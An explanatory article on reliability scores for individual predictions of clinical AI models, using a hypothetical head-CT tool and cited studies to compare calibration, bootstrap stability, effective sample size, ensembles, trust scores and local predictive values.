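# Reliability Scores for Individual Predictions of Clinical AI

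## What a reliability score is and what it can claim

A reliability score is a number, label or warning that appears beside one prediction of a clinical AI model to show the clinician how far she can trust that prediction. Clinical AI models use scans, laboratory values or health records to estimate whether a patient has a condition or will develop one. Developers usually report a model's average performance over a large group of test patients, whereas a reliability score concerns a single patient. It may be a percentage, a coloured light, a banner reading "low confidence", or a blank in place of the prediction. The score may come from the model that makes the prediction, called the primary model, or from something built around it.

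In a hypothetical case, a man comes to an emergency department after a fall, and an AI tool labels his head CT "no bleeding". The radiologist must decide whether to accept the label or go through the images again slice by slice. She knows that in the vendor's test on 1,000 scans, the tool correctly labeled 90 of the 100 scans with bleeding and 855 of the 900 without, an accuracy of 94.5%.

This accuracy covers both scans the tool cleared and scans it did not, and the tool cleared hers. In the test, it cleared 865 scans, of which 10, or about 1.2%, had bleeding. That percentage depends on prevalence, the share of patients in a setting who have the condition. If the tool catches bleeds and clears healthy scans at the same rates everywhere, then in a clinic where 2% of scanned patients have a bleed, about 0.2% of the scans it clears will have one. On a ward where 40% of scanned patients have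 a bleed, the figure is 6.6%. Even if she knows the prevalence exactly, she has only a rate for a group of scans and no way to tell whether the scan on her screen is one of those with a missed bleed.

A model's errors are not spread evenly across patients, so a score for each prediction might be more informative than overall accuracy. *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why a mostly accurate model can do badly on particular people: the training data included few patients like them, much of the data for their group was missing, the model extrapolates beyond what its data support, or the case is intrinsically borderline. A useful score would detect at least some of these problems. The main test of any reliability score is whether it is lower when the prediction is wrong.

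### From a probability to a label

Most classifiers compute a probability and then convert it to a label. The CT tool computes the probability of bleeding and labels the scan "bleeding" if that probability reaches a threshold set by the developers, say 0.10. The radiologist therefore sees the same label, "no bleeding", for a scan at 0.01 and a scan at 0.09. The simplest reliability score, model confidence, distinguishes the two scans. It is the probability that the primary model assigns to its own answer, which is 0.99 for the first scan and 0.91 for the second.

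If the threshold is low enough, a scan at 0.12 gets the label "bleeding" even though the tool assigns a probability of 0.88 to no bleeding. The model confidence in the displayed label is then only 0.12. Developers often choose low thresholds because a missed bleed does more harm than an unnecessary second look. Buyers therefore need to know which answer the displayed percentage refers to.

A score can be good in two separate ways, calibration and error ranking. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many cases, so that about 95 in 100 labels with a confidence of 0.95 are right. Error ranking is how well a score places wrong predictions below right ones, whatever its absolute values. If the CT tool gave all 1,000 test scans a confidence of 0.945, and 945 of its labels were right, its calibration on that test would be perfect. But the radiologist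 couldn't use the score to find the 55 wrong labels, because they would have the same confidence as the right ones. If every right label instead had a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, anyone who knew to set a threshold between those values could pick out every error. Calibration would be very poor, though, because all the labels at 0.98 would be wrong. The radiologist needs error ranking to choose which scans to reread, and calibration to know how much risk remains in the others. The section on testing gives the formulas for both.

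Users have most reason to fear silent failures, which are wrong predictions with high reliability scores. Calibration does not rule them out. Even when the scores are well calibrated, about ten of every 1,000 labels scored 0.99 are wrong.

### The case for a score on every prediction

Three papers argue for attaching a measure of uncertainty to each prediction. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) notes that physicians ask a colleague about unusual cases, and argues that medical AI should similarly be able to return "I don't know" so that a person looks again or orders another test. It reports that four of the most widely cited medical machine-learning models published since 2016 had no way to abstain, and compares such models to a hurricane forecast that gives one point of landfall without the cone of uncertainty around it.

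*Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* (Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2023) argues that a patient who asks "Are you sure?" wants to know about her own diagnosis, which an average over other people cannot tell her. The paper also considers model confidence insufficient. A model may be 95% confident that migraine explains a headache, but that percentage reflects the model's own assessment of the patient's features, and a badly trained model can give confident and incorrect advice. The paper favours conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen average rate. For the headache, the clinician would receive a list of possible diagnoses, which would be longer when the model is less certain.

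Chakraborti and colleagues argue that a clinician learns almost nothing from a highly uncertain prediction that a patient does not have a disease, because every outcome remains open. They suggest that a confident prediction of a moderate outcome may reassure the patient more, since it excludes the worst outcomes.

They also acknowledge a gap in conformal prediction, the method both papers favour. Its guarantee holds on average over patients, so it can fail for some groups while others make up the difference. Suppose one patient in ten is a child, and the sets contain the true diagnosis for 97% of adults and 77% of children. The overall rate is 95%, as promised. The radiologist's complaint about average accuracy therefore applies to average coverage too. Developers can calibrate separately for each age group, though this leaves fewer cases for each calibration, and Chakraborti and colleagues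 note that an exact guarantee for each individual is impossible without assumptions about how the data are distributed.

All three papers argue from examples and statistical theory. They make a good case that a clinician needs more than average accuracy. Only testing can show whether the available scores meet that need, and some of the papers' claims are untested expectations. For instance, Kompa and colleagues write that a model that locates organs on MRI would be highly uncertain about a patient whose organs are mirrored, but they did not test this.

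### Four claims that a score can carry

A vendor who prints "reliability: high" beside a label may mean any of four things, and the display rarely shows which.

| Claim | What it amounts to for the head CT | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | "No bleeding" is probably the right label | Reference labels for many scans with similar scores |
| Stability | The tool's estimate would change little if its developers had trained it on other patients from the same population | Retraining on fresh or resampled patients |
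| Resemblance | This patient's scan is like the scans in the training data | A measure of distance from those scans |
| Agreement | Other models give the same answer | Running those models on the scan |

The radiologist wants to know only whether the prediction is correct. Stability, resemblance and agreement are evidence of correctness, but the strength of that evidence depends on the model and the setting. Any of the four can hold when another fails.

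A label can be stable without being correct. If the tool misses thin bleeds along the inside of the skull, and would still miss them however many times it was retrained, its label on such a scan is stable but wrong. A borderline scan may also get the right label even though a different training sample would have put it on the wrong side of the threshold.

Resemblance to the training data doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either. A scan from the same type of machine and the same kind of patient as the training data can contain a bleed of a few millimetres that the tool misses. A patient with a metal plate in his skull may look unlike anyone in the training data, yet have a bleed so large that the tool labels the scan correctly. Kompa and colleagues observe that many methods of computing uncertainty are based on the distance between a new case and earlier ones. A score based on that distance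 is likely to flag the unusual scan and miss the ordinary one with a small bleed.

Whether agreement indicates a correct answer depends on the other models. Five tools trained on labels from the same reporting team may all repeat that team's mistakes and agree on a wrong answer. Four weaker tools may miss a bleed that the primary model has detected, and their disagreement then casts doubt on a correct answer. Agreement still appeals to hospitals because it requires no access to the primary model's internals. The monitoring ensemble for brain bleeds discussed under "Scoring a closed model from the outside" relies on agreement.

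Published data help distinguish the remaining pairs, which sound like near-synonyms. Stability, for example, is possible without agreement. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) applied thousands of models that estimate whether an ovarian tumour is malignant to the same 100 patients. When they kept the modelling choices fixed and redrew the 10,000 training patients, the middle 95% of estimates for one patient spanned 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The span rose to 0.39 when they also varied defensible choices, such as the type of model, the way of measuring the tumour and the hospital that supplied the training data. A developer who retrained only her own model would therefore have reported a very steady estimate, even though a competitor could have reported a very different one.

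An estimate can also be stable for a patient who does not resemble the training data. Logistic regression, a standard formula for turning patient characteristics into a probability, pushes its estimates towards 0 or 1 as the characteristics become more extreme. Those estimates barely change when the model is retrained. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Effective sample size* that extreme extrapolation can therefore look like great certainty. Estimates can also be unstable for patients who closely resemble the training data. In *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) fitted five kinds of model to the records of 23,034 heart attack patients and examined the estimates for those same patients. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, gave highly unstable estimates for most of them, even though no patient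 can resemble the training data more closely than one who is in it.

That study also shows that resemblance to the training data doesn't ensure agreement between models, because its five models often assigned quite different risks to the same training patient. Models can also agree on a patient whom none of them is equipped to judge. If every available CT tool was trained on scans of adults, the tools' agreement about a two-year-old is little evidence that they are right.

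Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that no single measure of uncertainty is best. Vendors therefore need to state what a score is meant to show before anyone can test it. For example, a vendor may show that a model's predictions are stable without showing that they are correct.

### When the prediction is a risk

So far the prediction has been a label, which a reference standard can show to be right or wrong. Many clinical models output only a probability, and a single outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong unless it was exactly 0 or 1. In GUSTO-I, a trial dataset that researchers often use to illustrate such models, 2,851 of 40,830 heart attack patients (7.0%) died within 30 days. If a model gives a new patient a 7% risk of death, neither his death nor his survival would show whether the estimate was right, because about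 seven of every 100 patients with a true risk of 7% die and the rest survive.

Barreñada and colleagues define a patient's estimated risk as the probability of the event among people with the same values of the model's predictors. Every patient belongs to indefinitely many such groups. A man of 70 has one risk among men of 70, another among men of 70 with diabetes, and a third among those who also arrived in shock, and all three can be accurate for their groups. Barreñada and colleagues therefore conclude that truly individual risks do not exist. On this view, a reliability score cannot measure how far an estimate is from the patient's real risk, but one can still examine whether the estimate is stable and whether it is calibrated among similar patients.

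Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, treat stability as a key part of reliability. They ask how different a model and its predictions would be if its developers had drawn another sample of the same size from the same population. They estimate this with the bootstrap. They draw patients at random from the training set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, then refit the model, and do this many times. The spread of the resulting estimates for one patient measures instability. They built one model on all the GUSTO patients and another on a random 500, of whom 35 had died. For one person, the smaller sample's model gave a risk of 0.24, with a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. The person could therefore be at fairly low risk or at very high risk, which the estimate alone does not show.

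Kompa and colleagues give a smaller example with two patients, in which they refitted a logistic regression model of heart disease on 1,000 bootstrapped datasets. The average estimated risk was 55% for patient 1 and 65% for patient 2, with standard deviations of 7.6 and 15.3 percentage points, respectively. They propose flagging patient 2's prediction as possibly wrong and gathering more information about that patient before deciding.

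Whether patient 2 is the one to flag depends on how the estimate will be used. If a clinician treats everyone above 50%, and the estimates follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, about a quarter of the refitted models would put patient 1 below the threshold, compared with about a sixth for patient 2. Patient 1's estimate varies less, but the treatment decision is less stable because the estimate lies closer to the threshold. Riley and colleagues suggest computing the share of a patient's estimates that fall on each side of the threshold. They also describe a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a risk of 0.05 or more. His estimated risk is 0.051 from the fitted formula but averages 0.047 across the bootstrapped models, so accounting for the uncertainty reverses the recommendation.

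### Effective sample size

A standard deviation of 15.3 points means little to most clinicians, let alone patients. Thomassen and colleagues proposed in 2023 to translate it into a number of people. Imagine a group of N patients who all share the new patient's characteristics, and suppose someone simply counted how many of them had the outcome. If the true risk is p, the variance of the observed proportion is p(1 − p)/N. The effective sample size is the N at which this variance equals the variance of the model's estimate:

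N = p(1 − p) / variance of the estimated risk

For Kompa's patient 1 this gives 0.55 × 0.45 / 0.076², or about 43. For patient 2 it gives 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.153², or about 10, so his estimate is about as informative as observing the outcomes of ten similar patients.

Effective sample size shows how little information a large study may contain about a rare kind of patient. In a subset of 1,214 GUSTO patients, 28 arrived in shock. Using a linear model of age and shock, Thomassen and colleagues found effective sample sizes between 25.2 and 28.0 for these patients. A doctor would therefore mislead one of them by saying that his prediction rested on 1,214 people, even though the study did include that many.

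In 2025 the method could be used with machine-learning models, for which no formula gives the variance. The developers fit about 200 bootstrap models alongside the main one, save them, and run each new patient's data through all of them. The results for the 23,034 American patients in GUSTO were as follows.

| Model | Median effective sample size | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
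| Elastic net (a regression that shrinks weak effects) | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

On 17,796 patients from other countries, all five models had a c-statistic of 0.82 or 0.83. The c-statistic is the chance that a patient who died had been given a higher predicted risk than a patient who survived. It measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, unlike error ranking, which ranks predictions by whether they are right. A hospital comparing the models on this measure would have found almost no difference between them, even though the random forest based its estimates for half the patients on the equivalent of four people or fewer.

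The highest effective sample size for logistic regression, 63,125, exceeds the number of patients in the study. Values this high occur for patients with extremely low predicted risks. This is the same extrapolation problem, because the formula gives high certainty near 0 or 1, however unusual the patient. The measure also relies on the model being correct. Thomassen and colleagues found that the ordinary bootstrap substantially overestimated effective sample sizes for random forests in simulations, and that drawing simulated outcomes from the fitted model worked better. A buyer who receives an effective sample size should ask which of these two methods the vendor used.

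Effective sample size measures only the stability of an estimate, and a stable estimate can be consistently wrong. Calibration checks for this by comparing estimated risks with outcomes in a new set of patients. In a validation of a breast cancer recurrence model that Riley and colleagues discuss, patients with an estimated five-year risk of 0.2 had an actual risk between about 0.25 and 0.45. Resampling the original data would not have revealed this gap. The model probably underestimated these women's risk, though chance could also explain the difference.

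Calibration is also limited as evidence about one person, because patients with the same estimate can differ. Some of the women at 0.2 may have that estimate because of their age and others because of their tumour size, and it may be too low for one group and too high for the other. Developers can draw separate calibration curves by age, sex or ethnic group, but each curve is then based on fewer patients, so its interval is wider. Choosing "similar patients" therefore always means compromising between a group that closely resembles the patient and one large enough to give a precise result.

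### What more data would and would not reduce

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and noise in the thing measured. A low score that reflects epistemic uncertainty is a reason to find out more. But if two patients match on everything the best possible model could use and only one of them dies, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and more training cases will not help predict which one.

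"More data" can mean more patients in the training set or more information about this patient, such as a second scan or a blood test. Banerji and colleagues mean the latter when they mention additional diagnostic tests as a way to reduce epistemic uncertainty. But using more information about a patient can leave the model with fewer similar patients to learn from. When Thomassen and colleagues added shock to a model that had used only age, the estimates for patients in shock may have come closer to the truth, but their effective sample sizes fell dramatically because the model now relied on 28 people instead of everyone of a similar age.

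Training on more patients also does little to reduce the spread when modelling and measurement choices vary. In the ovarian tumour study, enlarging the training set from 400 to 10,000 patients cut the spread due to sampling alone from 0.22 to 0.04. When the modelling and measurement choices varied too, the spread fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. At a 10% threshold for surgery, the share of models that contradicted the majority about a given patient fell from 12% to 11%. The large training sets were synthetic, generated from about a thousand real patients, and malignancy was common, at 37%, which widens the spread. According to the paper, the results probably understate the overall problem, because the set of six predictors never varied. To reduce the uncertainty that larger training sets don't remove, the paper recommends common definitions, standardised measurement, validation at several hospitals,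 and attention to prevalence, which differs between sites.

They do not conclude that hospitals should give up such models. A model can improve decisions across a population even if an equally good model would have advised some of the same patients differently. That is a fair defence of the model, but it does less to defend a reliability score that reflects only sampling. Such a score will look excellent on a large dataset while leaving out most of the disagreement between models.

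Errors in the reference label, the answer that developers treat as true when they train and test a model, also affect both predicted labels and predicted risks. Barreñada and colleagues note that people label medical images differently, and that hospitals define and measure outcomes such as delirium or bloodstream infection in different ways. Suppose the radiologists who labelled the CT training set overlooked some thin bleeds. The tool would learn to clear such scans, and the vendor's test, labelled by the same team, would count each miss as a correct answer. Training on more scans labelled the same way would only make the tool more certain. A reliability score built on these labels would be high for those scans, and a test of the score against the same labels would count the silent failures as successes. Finding these failures requires a better reference, such as a second independent reading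 or a follow-up scan.

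## Computing a score from the model's own outputs and internals

The developers of the head CT tool can compute a reliability score from the tool's output probabilities, from the numbers inside the network that lead to them, or from the training scans. A hospital that buys the tool may have only the probabilities, which would limit it to methods that need nothing else. The simplest method needs only the probability of the displayed label.

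### Softmax confidence

A neural network that classifies images computes one number for each possible answer, called a logit. Logits can have any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of answer k = exp(logit of k) / sum of exp(logit) over all answers

Suppose the CT tool computes a logit of 4 for "no bleeding" and 1 for "bleeding". Since exp(4) is 54.6 and exp(1) is 2.7, the probability of "no bleeding" is 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7), or 0.95. Softmax confidence is the probability of the displayed answer, and it is the usual form of model confidence for a neural network. It requires no extra computation. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared eight more elaborate scores with this baseline and found that none consistently beat it.

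*MLHNet-Lung*, a 2026 paper, describes a network that sorts lung CT images into several classes and whose softmax confidence worked fairly well. Mean confidence was 0.963 for correct predictions and 0.475 for wrong ones. Even so, six wrong predictions had a confidence above 0.70, and a radiologist who reread only the images below that value would miss all six. The expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy) was a reasonable 0.041, but the paper acknowledges that the network still needs testing on patients from elsewhere.

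Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between logits and rises quickly as they widen. With two possible answers, a gap of 3 gives a confidence of 0.95 and a gap of 6 gives 0.998. An unusual scan can produce a wide gap because its features are extreme, which is the extrapolation problem already described for logistic regression. In *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022) review conflicting results on whether to rely on these probabilities. Some researchers found that wrong predictions usually have lower probabilities than right ones. Others found that calibration deteriorates under distribution shift, when patients or scanners differ from those in the training data, so softmax confidence may be least trustworthy in the cases where a hospital most needs a warning.

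### Temperature scaling

Many networks are overconfident, and temperature scaling is a simple correction. Developers divide every logit by the same positive number, the temperature, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 2, logits of 4 and 1 become 2 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.82. A temperature below 1 would raise the confidence. Developers usually choose the temperature whose probabilities best fit labelled cases that were not used for training. The method requires no retraining and negligible extra computing.

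Some developers of clinical AI adjust the model's confidence before displaying it. For example, the heart attack prognosis system in *Acute myocardial infarction prognosis prediction with reliable and interpretable artificial intelligence system* (2024) calibrates its confidence so that clinicians can judge how much to trust each prediction.

With two possible answers, temperature scaling cannot change which predictions have the lowest confidence. If d is the logit of the displayed answer minus the logit of the other one, and T is the temperature, then

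confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

A larger d gives a higher confidence at every temperature, so scaling does not change the order of the cases. The radiologist who rereads the 50 least certain scans would therefore reread the same 50. But scaling moves the probabilities relative to a fixed threshold. At a temperature of 2, a 0.10 probability of bleeding becomes 0.25, so the developers would have to raise the CT tool's threshold from 0.10 to 0.25 to keep its labels unchanged.

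With three or more answers, the order can change. Suppose another version of the tool chooses between "no bleeding", "bleeding inside the brain" and "bleeding around the brain", and labels both of these scans "no bleeding":

| | Logits | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 4, 1, 1 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Scan B | 4, 2, −4 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

Scan A has two moderately unlikely alternatives, while scan B has one that is more likely and one that is almost impossible. Raising the temperature gives more weight to the unlikely alternatives, and scan A has two of them. Bernhardt and colleagues write that temperature scaling doesn't affect a model's ability to detect its own failures. That is true with two classes, but not generally with more.

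Temperature scaling also applies the same correction to every patient's prediction. If a network is overconfident about children and underconfident about adults, a single temperature cannot fix both. A temperature chosen at one hospital may also be wrong at another.

Some scores that look new are only a transformation of the calibrated probability. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) proposes a score R = exp(−λd), where λ is a constant and d is the Fisher-Rao distance, which measures how far the calibrated probabilities are from complete certainty in the chosen class. The mean score was 0.579 for 259 correct predictions and 0.371 for 51 errors. But under the usual formula for this distance, d equals 2 arccos(√p), where p is the calibrated probability of the chosen class. R therefore ranks cases in the same order as p, and the paper's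 threshold of 0.445 corresponds to a probability of about 0.84. A buyer offered a score with an unfamiliar name should ask whether it ranks cases differently from the model's own probability.

### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A neural network starts training from random values and usually processes the training images in random order, so training it again on the same images gives a somewhat different network. In a deep ensemble, developers train several networks for the same task, run each new scan through all of them and average the resulting probabilities. They treat disagreement between the networks as uncertainty.

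Two hypothetical scans show how the average alone can hide that disagreement. The last three rows use entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a probability p, entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches 1 when p is 0.5.

| | Scan C | Scan D |
|---|---|---|
| Five members' probabilities of bleeding | 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.60, 0.80 |
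| Mean | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Entropy of the mean | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Mean of the members' entropies | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Difference between the two entropies | 0.00 | 0.42 |

At the CT tool's threshold of 0.10, the ensemble would label both scans "bleeding", although three of the five members would have cleared scan D. Researchers commonly treat the mean of the members' entropies as aleatoric uncertainty and the difference in the last row as epistemic uncertainty. By this measure, the uncertainty about scan C is almost entirely aleatoric, while nearly half of the uncertainty about scan D is epistemic because the members disagree.

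A vendor who displays only the disagreement would give scan C an excellent score, because the members' probabilities are nearly identical. But those probabilities are all about 30%, so the displayed label "bleeding" is probably wrong. Buyers should ask whether an ensemble's score reflects the average probability, the disagreement or both.

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. It also changes the prediction, because the displayed probability is now the average of the five outputs. A hospital that wants to keep its original tool can continue to display that tool's prediction and use the other networks only to measure disagreement.

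Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble but needs only one network. During training, dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally stop using it when training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same scan through the network several times with different units switched off, and average the results. They can use either the average probability of the chosen class or the entropy as the score. Bernhardt and colleagues switched off 10% of units, ran each image ten times, and found no notable improvement with more runs. The method works only if the network contains dropout layers and the user can switch them on.

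Two related methods also generate several versions of one network. The Laplace approximation estimates how far the trained network's parameters could plausibly vary, and developers can apply it to a finished model. SWAG collects the parameters the network passes through late in training and samples new versions near them, so it requires a special training run.

All these methods compare versions of a network that learned from the same training data, so every version can repeat the same systematic errors in that data's labels. Comparing networks of the same design also misses most of the variation that Barreñada and colleagues found between modelling and measurement choices.

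### The trust score and ConfidNet

Before computing the logits, a neural network condenses each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar embeddings produce similar outputs. Developers with access to the embeddings can check whether a new scan's embedding lies among those of training scans with the predicted label or those with a different label.

The trust score makes this comparison with two distances:

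trust score = distance to the nearest training case of any other class / distance to the nearest training case of the predicted class

If the tool labels a scan "no bleeding", the trust score is the distance to the nearest training scan with bleeding divided by the distance to the nearest one without. If those distances are 6 and 2 units, the score is 3. If they are 2 and 6 units, the score is 0.33, because the scan is closer to one with bleeding. In the original method, as Nicora and colleagues describe it, developers first remove likely outliers from each class so that a single odd training case cannot determine the result. They don't have to retrain the network, but they must keep the training embeddings and search them for every new patient.

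The trust score has no upper limit and isn't a probability, so a score of 3 has no fixed meaning across models. It also doesn't reflect how far a scan is from the training data. A scan at distances of 20 and 60 doesn't closely resemble anything in the training data, but it scores 3, just like the scan at 2 and 6.

The trust score also depends on how well the network separates the classes. Bernhardt and colleagues found that it did much worse than softmax confidence on microscope images of kidney cells and on chest X-rays with possible pneumonia, though it did well on other datasets. When they plotted the embeddings, the classes overlapped more in the two datasets where it did worse. If scans with and without bleeding are mixed together, the label of the nearest scan is little help in judging whether a prediction is correct.

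ConfidNet, a second network, instead uses the embedding to estimate the probability that the primary model assigned to the true class. If a labelled training scan has a bleed and the CT tool gives bleeding a probability of 0.09, ConfidNet learns to output 0.09 for that scan, even though the tool's confidence in its wrong label is 0.91. The true class of a new scan is unknown, so ConfidNet has to estimate this probability. The primary model doesn't change, but developers need labelled cases and access to the primary model's internals to train ConfidNet.

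This target is sensible for two classes and a threshold of 0.5, because the true class has a probability above 0.5 when the label is right and below 0.5 when it is wrong. This no longer holds with the CT tool's threshold of 0.10. If the tool gives a healthy scan a 0.12 probability of bleeding, it wrongly labels the scan "bleeding". A perfectly trained ConfidNet would give this wrong label a score of 0.88, the probability of the true class, "no bleeding". A scan with a bleed and the same 0.12 probability would be labeled correctly but score only 0.12. For a tool with a low threshold, developers would do better to train the second network to predict whether the displayed label is correct.

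Such a network also needs mistakes to learn from, but modern networks often make very few on their training images. The vendor's test set of 1,000 scans contained 55 errors, only ten of which were missed bleeds, and that is very few for learning what a missed bleed looks like. If the vendor trained the second network on these scans, it would need new ones to test the score.

### Closeness to the training data and local accuracy

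Patient records consist of named variables such as age and blood pressure, so developers can measure similarity between patients without looking inside the model. Nicora and colleagues base their score on two principles from earlier work on safe machine learning. The density principle requires the new patient to be close to the training data. The local fit principle requires the model to have been accurate for the training patients most like the new patient. A prediction counts as reliable only if it meets both requirements.

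For the density check, they use the training data to find a border for each variable and count how many of the new patient's values fall outside it:

density reliability = 1 − (variables outside the border / all variables)

If 3 of 20 values fall outside, the result is 0.85. The local fit check measures the model's accuracy on the nearest training patients. The user has to set a threshold for each check and choose the number of neighbours and the distance measure.

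Checking variables one at a time misses impossible combinations. In a training set that covers all ages, a weight of 12 kg and an age of 70 would each be within the border, though no training patient had both. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

Nicora and colleagues tested the method on records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care admissions. They trained a random forest on men's records to predict death in hospital, then tested it on 3,166 patients, 72% of whom were women. They compared their score with one based on the random forest's uncertainty.

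| Score and group | Patients | Wrong predictions | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and local fit: reliable | 1,424 | 0 | 0% |
| Density and local fit: unreliable | 1,732 | 467 | 27% |
| Forest's own uncertainty: reliable | 2,139 | 129 | 6% |
| Forest's own uncertainty: unreliable | 1,027 | 348 | 34% |

The published counts for density and local fit show no errors among the 1,424 predictions in the reliable group, but they omit ten patients who died after the model had predicted survival. Even if all ten belonged in that group, its error rate would be only 0.7%. The method also flagged 55% of patients, compared with 32% for the forest's own uncertainty, so some of its advantage comes from flagging more people. Nearly three quarters of its flags were false alarms.

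The primary model was also very weak, detecting only 31 of 478 deaths and predicting survival for 98% of patients. When a model predicts survival for almost everyone, its accuracy among similar patients is close to their survival rate. The local fit check may therefore have worked mainly as a second, better predictor of death. Only 8 of the 1,424 patients in the reliable group died (0.6%), compared with 15% of all test patients. A hospital with these results should consider replacing the mortality model before adding a reliability score to it.

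The training data contained no women, yet the score rated 44% of predictions for women as reliable, close to the 47% for men. That may be appropriate, since the model performed only slightly worse on women, but it shows that a density check can miss a large difference between training and test patients.

The method requires training data at the time of use, but hospitals often cannot share patient records. Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, replace the stored data with two extra models, available in a software package called relAI. One of these, an autoencoder, performs the density check. It is a network that compresses a patient's values and then reconstructs them. It is trained to reconstruct the training patients' values accurately, so a large reconstruction error suggests that a new patient differs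 from them. The error is the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed values.

For the local fit check, the developers create artificial patients by adding random noise to the training records. They label each one reliable or unreliable according to the primary model's accuracy on its nearest training patients, and train a second classifier to predict that label. The hospital then needs only the autoencoder and the classifier. In one experiment, Peracchio and colleagues used five neighbours and required an accuracy of at least 0.85. The model therefore had to be right about all five, because four out of five is only 0.8.

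In a simulation with two variables, the autoencoder flagged 938 of 1,200 cases that came from a different distribution. The rest lay in a region that also contained training cases. A harder test used multiple sclerosis patients. All the training patients had been diagnosed within 500 days, but 165 of the 202 test patients had waited longer. The researchers removed the delay from the data to see whether the autoencoder could detect these patients from their other characteristics.

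The autoencoder flagged 140 of the 202 patients. The median delay was 1,476 days among flagged patients and about 870 among the others, and the primary model performed considerably better on the patients the autoencoder did not flag. But the published quartiles imply that the autoencoder also flagged at least 21 of the 37 patients (57%) whose delay was within the training range, compared with between 64% and 72% of patients with longer delays. On these figures, it was at best modestly better than chance at distinguishing the two groups.

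The autoencoder also flagged some groups more often than others. It flagged 54% of patients from towns, 86% from rural areas and 90% from cities, as well as all five patients who were not white. Peracchio and colleagues suggest that the method could help detect unfairness. It could also cause unfairness if clinicians ignore useful predictions for patients from groups that are rare in the training data.

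Confidence estimates for groups of similar patients can provide information that individual scores miss. *Predictive Performance Precision Analysis in Medicine* (2025) introduced MED3pa, a method that combines a confidence estimate for the individual patient with one for patients who share the same attributes. A related study listed by Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, introduced artificial changes into the data for particular subgroups of intensive care patients. A change related to age was undetectable in the population as a whole but showed up in specific patient profiles. Changes related to sex and race showed up so broadly that it was hard to tell which patients were most affected.

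### Local and Credible Predictive Values

A hospital that can see only the tool's confidence can still check what that confidence has meant for its own patients. Cabitza (2026), in *Calibration-informed metrics for instance-level predictive reliability in medical AI*, proposes two measures for this. The Local Predictive Value is the share of correct predictions among earlier cases with a similar confidence:

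Local Predictive Value = correct predictions with similar confidence / all predictions with similar confidence

Suppose the CT tool clears a new scan with a confidence of 0.91. The hospital finds eight earlier scans that the tool cleared with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.92, and six of them had no bleeding. The Local Predictive Value is therefore 0.75, well below the displayed 0.91. But eight scans are too few for a firm estimate, since one more missed bleed would have lowered the value to 0.63.

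The Credible Predictive Value combines the local result with the tool's overall predictive value. In the vendor's test, 855 of the 865 cleared scans had no bleeding, so the overall value is 0.988. A simple version of the calculation treats this as if it came from a fixed number of additional cases, say 20:

(6 + 20 × 0.988) / (8 + 20) = 0.92

If the hospital instead had 80 similar scans, 60 of them correctly cleared, the same calculation would give 0.80 because the local evidence would count for more. The full method also produces a range of plausible values.

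With few local cases, the Credible Predictive Value stays close to the overall value, which may be too optimistic. In the example, a radiologist who saw only the 0.92 would not know that two of eight similar scans had a missed bleed. Cabitza treats a large difference between the two measures as a sign that the local evidence is insufficient or misleading. Showing both values and the number of similar cases would let the radiologist see this herself.

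Narrowing a confidence band makes the cases in it more alike but leaves fewer of them. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) replaces separate bands with a continuous curve and uses the bootstrap to compute an interval at any given confidence. In *Towards a Rigorous Calibration Assessment Framework*, Famiglini, Campagner and Cabitza (2023) measure calibration in each band by dividing the gap between stated and observed probability by the largest possible gap in that band, then subtracting the result from 1. A stated probability of 0.91 and an observed probability of 0.75 would give 0.82. The results for each band can show that a model is overconfident in one band and underconfident in another, which an overall measure can hide.

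*Making AI severity scores more reliable in radiology*, a trade press article, similarly recommends using the hospital's own data to show how often positive and negative results are wrong at each score threshold. At the CT tool's threshold of 0.10, about 1.2% of negative results in the vendor's test were wrong. But that figure includes all the scans with a probability near zero, so it understates the chance of error for a scan at 0.09. The Local Predictive Value would be calculated only from scans near 0.09.

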